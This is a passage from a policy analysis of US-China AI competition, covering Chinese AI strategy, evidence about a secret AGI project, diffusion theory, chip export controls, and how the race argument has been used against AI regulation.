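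In August 2025 the State Council issued the AI Plus initiative, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its main numerical targets are for adoption. New smart devices and AI agents should reach more than 70% of the relevant market by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, according to CSET's translation, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). These percentages are hard to interpret. If a phone with an AI assistant counts as a smart device, China could get close to the targets as people replace old phones, while rebuilding a factory around AI would be a much bigger change.

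AI Plus sets no target for reaching AGI or for overtaking the best American model. It does support research on new model designs and very large computing clusters, and it encourages young scientists to explore AI's "uncharted territories". Such work could bring AGI closer, whatever the government's reason for funding it.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, followed in March 2026. Chan told Congress a month later that it gives major priority to "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. The plan also calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome export controls, especially in semiconductors. A new national venture capital fund worth $138 billion has embodied AI among its main targets. Overall, Chan judged that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology to boost many industries, rather than AGI.

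Translation makes official intentions harder to read. In April 2023 the Politburo, a group of about two dozen senior Communist Party leaders, called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence". USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress, distinguishes China's term "general AI" from AGI. It defines general AI as AI with broad abilities, developed for purposes such as raising factory productivity and adapted to particular industries. An official who supports general AI may therefore only want a versatile industrial tool. But Chinese companies use the same term for AGI, so the term alone doesn't show which one a speaker means.

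### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction" argues that the race to AGI has so far been run mostly by American companies. They made AGI their goal, raised money to pursue it and named China as the rival they had to beat, while China's government prioritized economic uses of AI. If this is right, the companies have mainly been racing one another. Ó hÉigeartaigh also worries that believing in a race could cause one.

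Spending figures fit his argument. Chan reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. If Beijing believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world, it would have good reason to close some of this gap with public money.

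Low spending is weaker evidence about what Chinese companies want, because they are short of both chips and capital. They might be unable to spend $160 billion a year on AGI even if they badly wanted to build it.

The argument is therefore stronger for the Chinese state than for Chinese companies. It also covers only the period up to 2025, and Beijing could still change its mind, as Aschenbrenner expected it would.

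### Chinese companies and the state's interest

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's main objective. That September he described superintelligence as the ultimate goal. DeepSeek and Zhipu have also said they are working towards AGI. Such statements can attract investors and employees, as they do in America. DeepSeek's are harder to dismiss as a pitch to investors, because the company talked about AGI when it had no outside investors.

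State money gives the government influence over these companies, but it does not show that the government shares their ambition. A November 2026 report by two House committee chairmen found that China's state policy and capital support the release of open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The report calls this a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. If so, Beijing is competing for customers and influence, which it could do without AGI.

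China's armed forces are also interested in AI. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described military AI as a key front in great-power rivalry in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal. The House report has an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyberspace force. But armed forces can use AI to choose targets, break into networks or control drones without building AGI, so military interest is weak evidence of a race to AGI.

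The secrecy around DeepSeek is similarly ambiguous. Some of its employees reportedly had to hand over their passports, but a government might impose such rules either to protect an AGI project or just to stop a valuable company from losing staff and trade secrets to foreign rivals.

Official language became more competitive in 2026. In September Chen called AI "the main arena of global technological competition" in an article translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026*. He wanted China to treat AI as a strategic industry and use the state's ability to mobilise resources nationwide. Rao (2026) reported that month, in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, that Beijing had also rejected American calls to slow down. But Chen also told officials to emphasise applications, much as the earlier plans did. This looks like a stronger commitment to competing in AI generally,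 with no clear turn towards AGI.

### How to tell a secret project from none

A secret state project to build AGI would probably need hundreds of skilled researchers, large numbers of advanced chips and enough electricity to run them. Some fairly distinctive signs might be well-known scientists leaving their companies and ceasing to publish at about the same time, the state taking chips from private labs, or a huge data centre appearing with no known customer.

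Other signs fit either explanation. Moonshot and Z.ai are short of chips, which could mean China has too few or that a secret project is taking them. Huawei expects to produce 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, plans to deliver 500,000, according to Chan. The state could divert some of these unnoticed, but taking enough for a frontier project would make the private labs' shortage much worse.

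Chinese labs' habit of publishing their best models is better evidence. If the Chinese government thought a lead of a few months would decide the future, it would have a strong reason to stop Moonshot from giving its model weights to American competitors. This does not rule out a separate project, but it suggests that Beijing does not treat the country's best-known AI work as a secret weapon.

How much an unsuccessful search should reassure anyone depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% belief that a project exists, and thinks a search would detect a real one 70% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the new probability is:

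(0.10 × 0.30) ÷ (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90) ≈ 3%

If the search would detect a real project only 20% of the time, the probability falls just to about 8%.

China can keep a large technical project secret for a while. Chan compares its drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype of the most advanced kind of chip-printing machine early that year. The prototype stayed secret for months, but journalists found out about it long before the machine was ready for commercial use.

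Some Americans have worried that China might reach AGI by a different technical route while American companies concentrate on language models. RAND, an American think tank, looked for signs of this in a report that Zhou (2026) reproduced in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*. The transformer was the most common design in both countries. 刘 (2026), in *美智库*, reports that 28% of American AI developers and 27% of Chinese ones used it. Chinese companies therefore do not seem to be pursuing another route. But RAND could not identify the design at most companies, and it left out universities and state institutes, where a government might well put such a project.

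The public evidence is more consistent with China having no large AGI project than with it having a secret one. It is much less useful for judging whether China has a small research programme that the state could expand later.

### What Chinese officials say they fear

Chen's September article appeared in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator. He named six principal risks, including a threat to the political regime. *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Chen's greatest concern was that "hostile forces" could use AI for "cognitive warfare". They might invent political rumours and deepen social divisions with fake videos, AI-written text and automated accounts.

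He also warned that AI was getting better at finding flaws in computer systems and writing malware to exploit them. Foreign intelligence services could use AI to collect state secrets, trade secrets and personal data. Countries with an advantage in AI might also cite national security to restrict technology, monopolise industry standards and keep their models closed.

Chen runs an intelligence service, so he has an institutional reason to emphasise foreign threats. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he also used the article to call on the government to quickly build a comprehensive system for controlling AI risks. Even so, American officials share several of his fears, including AI-assisted hacking and a rival that uses its lead to set the rules.

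Chinese institutions have also discussed the danger that people could lose control of AI. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about this danger, and about the misuse of open-source models, in a new roadmap for Chinese safety standards. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a report for a forum organised by the Cyberspace Administration discussed loss of control as AI approaches superintelligence and warned of risks to strategic stability "and even human survival".

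That report is weaker evidence of official thinking than the standards roadmap. About 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed to the report, and Ó hÉigeartaigh led it jointly with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whereas regulators can turn standards into requirements for companies. A government that takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously has a reason not to rush towards superintelligence, but also a reason to want its own experts near the frontier.

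### Why use may matter more than invention

If China mainly wants to spread AI through its economy, it could gain power without ever having the best model. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the most developed argument for this in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Ding argues that general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses in many industries and lead to further inventions, shift national power mainly through diffusion. In his view, a country gains most when its businesses and workers use the technology widely, even if another country invented more of it.

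A simple version of the idea is:

national gain ≈ gain where people use the technology × share of the economy that uses it

If the best AI raises productivity by 10% wherever people use it, but only 30% of the inventing country's economy uses it, that country's total gain is 3%. A rival country whose model raises productivity by only 7.5% gains 4.5% if 60% of its economy uses it.

One of Ding's cases is the rise of the United States in the late nineteenth century. Germany led the chemical industry, and its companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes. But the United States became the leading industrial economy, which Ding attributes largely to its use of machine tools. These cut and shape metal so precisely that workers can fit parts together without filing each one by hand. American manufacturers used them to make sewing machines and bicycles, and later cars. These methods spread partly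 because the country trained many ordinary mechanical engineers and standardized the sizes of parts.

The case shows that a country can lead in an important science without becoming the strongest economic power. It is less clear how much diffusion contributed to the American rise, since the United States also had a large population, abundant resources and a huge domestic market. The theory does not necessarily favour China either, as Ding has argued that China has been weaker at spreading technologies than at inventing them, and that people who judge its power mainly by its research overestimate it.

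The main objection is that AI might speed up its own research. Machine tools helped to make better machine tools, but people still had to design them. If AI could do the designing, the first country to reach that point might pull away before its rival had time to benefit from diffusion. The size of a lead measured in months depends on how fast the leader improves:

leader's advantage = g^(months ahead ÷ 12)

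If the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year, a three-month lead gives it about 1.8 times as much effective compute as its rival. If automated research raised that growth to a thousandfold a year, the same lead would give it about 5.6 times as much.

This advantage would be decisive only if it gave the leader more than better scores before the follower automated its own research. A large gap in effective compute could let the leader control a rival's networks, or it could produce only a slightly better model if further gains became harder to find. Ding's historical cases cannot settle the question, because none involved a technology that did its own research. His theory is a good guide if AI progress stays roughly at its present pace, but not if self-improvement suddenly makes it much faster.

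### Business use

There is good evidence that American companies use AI widely. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of American businesses in a sample from the payments company Ramp paid for an AI product in September 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of companies used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

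Wide use has not yet brought large gains. The executives who used AI averaged only 1.5 hours a week with it, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise their companies' productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. For Ding's theory, how deeply companies use AI matters as much as how many have started using it.

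There seems to be no equally good figure for Chinese businesses. Cowhig reports that more than 500 million Chinese people, over a third of the population, had used AI applications by mid-2026. But that figure counts people who have tried an application, not companies that have changed how they work, so these numbers don't show which country's businesses use AI more.

RAND's August 2026 report, *AI Development in the United States and China*, does not fill this gap. Its dataset covers 743 American and 438 Chinese businesses that develop AI, and excludes companies that only use other developers' AI. The title of Zhou's article calls the report a survey of 1,181 companies, but RAND did not ask companies how much AI they used.

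刘 explains that the researchers began with 26,629 candidates from career histories, research papers, patents and lists of AI companies, and kept those with direct evidence of AI development. In January and February 2026, they used AI search agents to fill in details about each company. Human reviewers checked 25 randomly chosen companies without seeing the AI's answers, and the researchers kept only the categories in which the reviewers and the AI agreed more than 90% of the time.

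Sixty-one percent of the American companies sold only software, compared with 26% of the Chinese ones. The table's figures for humanoid robots come from Huxiu's *美国兰德智库扒完1181家中美AI公司，发现真正的中美AI差异* (2026), and the other percentages come from 刘. Multiplying the percentages by the number of companies in each sample gives the approximate totals.

| Field | US share | Chinese share | US companies | Chinese companies |
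|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 15% | 30% | 111 | 131 |
| Transport | 15% | 26% | 111 | 114 |
| Energy | 6% | 12% | 45 | 53 |
| Humanoid robots | 2% | 12% | 15 | 53 |
| Health and life sciences | 28% | 17% | 208 | 74 |
| Scientific research | 10% | 5% | 74 | 22 |
| Cybersecurity | 7% | 3% | 52 | 13 |

A far larger share of the Chinese companies than of the American ones work in the physical economy, but the total numbers are much closer. The two samples contain almost the same number of companies in transport, and China's lead in manufacturing is small. China has several times as many companies only in humanoid robots. RAND treats its Chinese counts as minimums because many Chinese companies disclose less, so China's true lead in these fields could be larger.

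More than half of the Chinese developers belong to diversified business groups, compared with 29% of the American ones. About 16% of the Chinese developers build AI mainly for use inside their own organisations, often at utilities, banks and telecoms companies. This might help AI spread, since a carmaker that develops its own AI already has factories to use it in. It might also leave smaller companies outside these groups with less AI to use.

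### Robots and electricity

China has a clear lead in factory automation. In 2024, it installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots, according to CIW. China makes nearly a third of the world's manufactured goods, which explains only part of its share of new robots. Most of these robots repeat movements that engineers have programmed, so the figure is better evidence of China's ability to adopt machinery than of its use of AI.

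In newer kinds of robots, each country has different strengths. Unitree, a Chinese company, said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chan thinks American companies may struggle to match this scale because China already has the suppliers. But he calls Waymo and Tesla the world leaders in self-driving cars, and counts Google DeepMind and the start-up Physical Intelligence among the best developers of AI models for robots.

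China also generates far more electricity than the United States, about 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024 compared with about 4,400, and it has been adding power stations much faster. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) includes energy among China's advantages. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used roughly 180 terawatt-hours in the United States in 2024 and 100 in China. That was about 4% of American electricity and 1% of China's, so China can expand its data centres with less strain on the grid.

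Abundant power can partly make up for weaker chips. Huawei connects hundreds of its chips into systems that perform well but use more electricity than comparable American ones for the same work, which is practical in a country with spare power. But electricity cannot replace chips that China is unable to make or buy, so the chip shortage probably outweighs the country's energy advantage in the near term. The United States more often lacks power and grid connections than chips, and this may become a bigger problem as data centres grow.

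### Chinese models around the world

Chinese open-weight models have spread quickly among software developers. On OpenRouter, which offers about 300 models, American models handled 85–90% of the text processed by the seven most used models in late 2024, and Chinese models handled almost none. By April 2026 the two countries' shares were about equal, according to 刘. Price is the most likely reason, since for many programming tasks the Chinese models performed nearly as well as the American ones at a quarter to a fifth of the cost.

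These figures exaggerate China's position in the whole market. OpenRouter attracts developers who care about cost and like open models, and its data exclude people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy directly from an AI developer. A separate RAND study of web traffic found that the Chinese share of worldwide use had risen from about 3% to 13%. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) notes that most people who use chatbots never compare prices, since free versions are widely available, and reports that Chinese models had largely caught up in the number of languages they support.

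Downloads are another incomplete measure. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and developers have built more new models on top of them. But a company may download a model many times without using it, or download it once and serve millions of customers with it. Nobody has to report running an open-weight model on private hardware, either. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese models were already widely used across the American economy but that much of this use was hard to track.

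It is also unclear who benefits from Chinese models. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Chan. Under Ding's theory, this use adds to American productivity although the model is Chinese. Alibaba earns nothing directly if Airbnb runs the free weights itself. Cheap Chinese models could therefore help AI diffuse through the American economy while taking customers from American AI companies.

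The House committee chairmen see a closer parallel with Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well, and which Congress later paid billions to remove. Dependence on an open-weight model is weaker in one respect because the developer cannot take back a copy that a customer has downloaded. But customers may rely on the developer for newer versions, and the chairmen warn that Chinese models may contain security problems that ordinary tests miss. They also found that China had begun to make money from the users it had gained, so the models may not stay as cheap or as open.

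## What policies has the race argument been used to justify?

American officials have used the race argument to justify both keeping advanced chips out of China and selling them there. Politicians and companies have also used it to oppose AI regulation and to ask for money, building permits and looser copyright rules. Some of these efforts failed, and the race was often not the main reason that others succeeded.

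### Chip exports from 2022 to 2026

Before 2022 the United States aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in chip technology. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said it should instead keep "as large of a lead as possible". Commerce Department officials repeated the phrase when they explained the export controls of 7 October, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022).

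The official announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), gave the narrower reason that the controls would restrict China's ability to buy or make certain high-end chips "used in military applications". The Cairo Review objects that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the armed forces. This weakens the military case for the controls, but not the argument that China's civilian progress is itself the danger.

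Since then the controls have generally tightened, though "in fits and starts", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

| Date | American decision | China's access to chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New performance limits that cover more chips | Tighter |
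| December 2024 | Controls on more Chinese companies and chipmaking tools | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Little change, as Trump officials said in May they would not enforce it |
| April 2025 | Halt to sales of Nvidia's H20 chip | Tighter |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for Nvidia's more powerful H200 | Looser |
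| November 2026 | Licences for many foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

The government rates chips by this formula:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number processed

The H200 can perform about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it rates about 15,800. The 2023 rules set the main limit at 4,800, and the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, rates about 2,400. The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review for chips rated below 21,000. That makes the H200 eligible for review, but not the newer B200, which rates about 36,000.

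Officials gave race-related reasons for both reversals in China's favour. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the administration halted H20 sales and allowed them again three months later. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that July that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. But he also said the decision was part of a trade deal over magnets made from rare earths, metals whose supply China dominates. China's restrictions on those exports had given it a strong bargaining position, so the trade deal probably explains the timing better than any change in views about AI.

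The decision to allow H200 chip sales to China also had several justifications. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), President Trump had decided to allow the sales "to strengthen national security". ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* records that Trump himself emphasised jobs, manufacturing and the benefit to taxpayers. He had also said the government would take 25% of the sales revenue. That money was a separate reason to allow the sales, though national security may have made the decision easier to defend.

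In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of these chips had reached China, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Beijing was also limiting imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. The US reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

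Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data centre products to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

### The new limits of November 2026

The latest rule, issued on Monday, 16 November, limits Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. It followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against the company. On the day the administration issued the rule, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed acting against Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

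*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's official release, attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, though Commerce normally writes such rules. The rule's stated purpose was to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power abroad. Lawmakers had pointed out this gap since at least 2025, when Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill to close it. The race argument was therefore available well before the rule, and the Megaspeed scandal probably explains why the administration acted when it did.

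The rule requires suppliers to add together the computing power that linked data centres provide to Chinese companies, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a cluster between buildings. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned businesses, and formally cancels most of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule.

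### Selling chips or withholding them

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026). People who favour withholding chips argue that Chinese labs lack computing power most of all, so each additional chip helps them close the gap. In July 2026, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American lead at six to nine months, and thought it could have been a year to 18 months if Chinese companies had not distilled American models (Seth, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, 2026). Nobody has measured the second figure. Tighter chip controls would not by themselves prevent distillation, though a lab still needs chips to train on answers copied from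 American models.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, also told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that "America must win the global AI competition." In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he argued that the country is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. He also said America should get the most advanced chips first and be able to buy more of them than any other country. He has warned that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market. David Sacks similarly argues that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a stronger incentive to make its own.

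The two sides disagree mainly about what China would do without American chips. If Huawei could soon make enough chips to replace them, a ban would give Huawei customers without depriving Chinese labs of much. If Huawei could not do so for ten years, American sales would give China computing power it could not get elsewhere.

Beijing's import limits weaken the case for selling chips to China. A government that restricts the H200 because it wants self-sufficiency is unlikely to let its companies become dependent on Nvidia. It can admit enough foreign chips to cover its shortages while reserving most domestic demand for Huawei. But the same limits reduce the harm American sales could do. The case for withholding chips is stronger over the next few years, when Chinese production will probably remain inadequate, than in the long run.

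At the Senate Banking Committee hearing, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's leading Democrat, accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of raising the company's profits by "putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China.

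Lawmakers were already trying to reduce the administration's discretion. In July they moved to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Proposals in the Senate would let Congress review sales of advanced chips to China, require tracking of chips after export, and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on equipment. Lawler's bill on remote access had passed the House, but none of these measures had become law by mid-November.

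### California's vetoed safety bill

The race argument was also prominent in the campaign against SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would have required their developers to test for the risk of catastrophic harm, keep a way to shut the models down and hire outside auditors. Opponents warned that the bill would help China take the lead, but California's legislature passed it in August 2024.

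Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. He argued that it regulated models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. He said a small model making decisions about medical care or the electricity grid could be more dangerous than a large one doing routine tasks, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also worried about curtailing innovation, but his veto message did not mention China.

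Newsom may have found the race argument persuasive without saying so. But California would have had a simpler reason to worry about innovation even if China had no AI industry, because most of the leading American AI companies are based in the state, where they employ people and pay taxes.

### The attempt to bar state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. Supporters said that different rules in 50 states would slow American companies. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote advertisements with the warning "we can't let China get the upper hand" and a trade association leader who called the ban "important in the race against China."

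The House vote is poor evidence that this argument convinced anyone, because the ban was a small part of a huge tax and spending bill. The bill passed by a single vote, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene later said she had voted for it without knowing it contained the ban. In the Senate, supporters made the ban a condition of receiving certain federal broadband money. Opponents included many Republican governors and the state attorneys general who would have had to stop enforcing laws on child safety and fraud.

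On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to one to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. Opposition to the ban was weaker than the margin suggests, since even Ted Cruz, its main supporter, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Still, concerns about children, artists' rights and the powers of the states had outweighed the race argument. An attempt to add similar language to the defence bill failed that December.

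Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he described the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". He directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered burdensome. States with such laws could lose some broadband funding. The order could not repeal a state law, since that requires a court ruling or an act of Congress.

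States continued to pass laws on frontier AI. In September 2025, a year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days after Trump's order. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, starting in January 2027. Illinois went further in July 2026, the same month as the alarm over Kimi K3. It enacted the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

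Opponents of regulation did weaken these laws somewhat. SB 53 left out the shutdown and audit requirements of SB 1047. New York's legislature had voted to prohibit the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated that provision away and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. It is hard to say how much of this was due to fear of China, since companies also complained about costs and conflicting state rules.

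### The AI Action Plan

The race argument influenced the executive branch most. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's safety reporting requirements and told agencies to change policies that might hold back AI. In July the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which made "dominance in this global race" its main goal. The plan called for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres, wider use of AI by the government and exports of complete American AI systems to allies.

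The plan also recommended that agencies consider a state's AI regulations when they award federal money. This resembled the ban that the Senate had rejected three weeks earlier, but with weaker penalties. The plan called for stricter enforcement of chip export controls, including ways to check where chips were after their sale. The administration used the race to justify reducing regulation of AI developers while increasing it for the companies that sell them chips.

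Some of the plan had little to do with competition, such as its call to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's main guide to managing AI risks. The administration would probably have wanted this change anyway, because it also opposed much federal work on those subjects outside AI. By contrast, the export programme is hard to explain without the race argument, because its purpose was to win foreign users before Chinese companies did.

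### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It proposed long-term government contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the highest priority for defence orders.

The commission offered little evidence that China had such a programme, and its 2026 paper on Chinese AI distinguished Beijing's interest in general-purpose AI from a pursuit of AGI. Congress has not created the programme. A year after the recommendation, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, comparing its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. But the mission directs the Energy Department to use AI and government data for scientific research, rather than to reach AGI first.

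### Military budgets, permits and copyright

Military officials have had more success with the race argument. Arbel and Tokson report that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI "a race" in which "speed wins" when he ordered the armed forces to integrate AI into more systems. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI for 2026, compared with $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, although the 2026 figure also includes substantial spending on drones.

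China was an important reason for this spending. The Pentagon plans for a possible war over Taiwan, and a larger Chinese force gives it a reason to want cheap autonomous weapons. But the war in Ukraine had also shown how useful drones were, so some of the increase would probably have happened without an AI race.

Companies also cited China when they asked for faster approval of data centres. In response, President Biden signed an order in January 2025 to make federal land available for AI data centres, and President Trump ordered agencies that July to speed up permits for projects needing more than 100 megawatts of power. The race argument appears to have made a difference, because both presidents justified their orders by the need to keep the American lead in AI. But their power was limited because most data centres stand on private land, where local governments decide on zoning and state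 regulators have a large say over electricity.

In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI used the race argument to ask the government to protect developers' ability to train models on copyrighted works without permission. The company wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers have unlimited data and American companies do not. This assumes that American courts would deny companies the data, but the courts might instead require companies to pay for it.

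Trump publicly sympathised with the companies, but the Action Plan did not propose a change to copyright law, and the issue went to the courts. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books when they trained their models, so they had not needed permission for the training itself. The rulings partly supported OpenAI's view of training, but they rested on copyright law, and neither judge relied on competition with China. One judge found that Anthropic had broken the law by keeping a library of pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. The other judge rejected the idea that rulings against AI companies would stop the technology, since companies expecting to earn so much could find a way to pay authors.

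### Abiri's objection to deregulation

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examines how the race argument is used against regulation. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to gain speed. He accepts the goal of national security for the sake of argument and asks whether deregulation would achieve it. That would be possible only if the lead lasted, regulation seriously slowed innovation, and the benefits of speed outweighed the added dangers, and Abiri rejects all three assumptions.

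He argues against the first that AI spreads too quickly for a lead to last. He cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in 13 months. These percentages are a poor measure of the gap's size because they come from the Arena's user ratings, which have an arbitrary zero point. Estimates of the lead in months are better evidence for his argument, because they have mostly stayed below a year. But even a short lead can last for years if the leader keeps improving, and American labs have held theirs since at least 2023.

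Abiri's evidence on the second assumption comes largely from environmental regulation. He cites a review by the economists Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, who found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. He also argues that clear rules attract investment by reducing uncertainty. The record in AI does not obviously support this argument, since the United States attracts by far the most private investment without a comprehensive federal AI law. However, its large capital markets and existing companies explain that investment better than light regulation does.

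On the third assumption, Abiri argues that deregulation would make cyberattacks, biological weapons and uncontrollable AI more likely. If every country removes its safeguards for fear that the others will, all become less secure.

The law professors Arbel and Tokson think an American lead in AI is worth having, as in any other competitive industry, but that it doesn't justify abandoning ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They argue that AI competition has no finish line and that new discoveries quickly help rivals. For example, OpenAI revealed little about how o1 worked, but its success showed other developers that reasoning models were worth pursuing.

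They acknowledge that leads in some technologies have lasted for decades, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, which require expensive factories and practical knowledge that is hard to copy. If ideas spread quickly but manufacturing skill does not, the race argument is a better argument for controlling chipmaking equipment than for removing safety rules from model developers.

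Arbel and Tokson also doubt that self-improving AI would produce a lasting lead, because diminishing returns or shortages of chips and power might slow progress. This is the most uncertain part of their case, since automated research could make a lead of a few months far more valuable.

### How much could regulation cost?

Supporters of deregulation can reply that heavy rules might use up a lead as small as the present one. Cruz warned against "European style regulations" for this reason. If a rule slows American progress by a fraction f and leaves Chinese progress unchanged, the cost is:

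months of lead lost each year = 12 × f

A 5% slowdown in American research would shorten the lead by 0.6 months a year, so a three-month lead would last five years. A 25% slowdown would eliminate it in one year. The more Chinese labs learn from American models, the more these figures overstate the danger, because slower American progress would slow those labs too. The reply is therefore sound in principle, but its strength depends on how much a particular rule slows research.

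The state laws that have passed probably place little burden on AI developers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require companies to publish documents and file reports, and they apply only to developers with large revenues. An annual audit takes more work, but it need not delay research. Requiring government approval before training each model could be a much larger burden. The race argument is often too general to distinguish between these cases, since people have used it to give similar warnings about modest reporting duties and strict limits on development.

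In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the EU's AI Act after industry and governments complained, which is some evidence that companies find heavier rules costly. But Europe had few frontier developers before the Act began taking effect in August 2024, so the law cannot be the main reason Europe is behind.

### China's binding AI rules

China regulated AI earlier and more broadly than the United States did, so if any binding regulation caused a country to lose the race, China should have fallen further behind. It introduced rules for recommendation algorithms in 2022, for synthetic media in January 2023 and for generative AI services that August. Since September 2025 it has required labels on AI-generated content.

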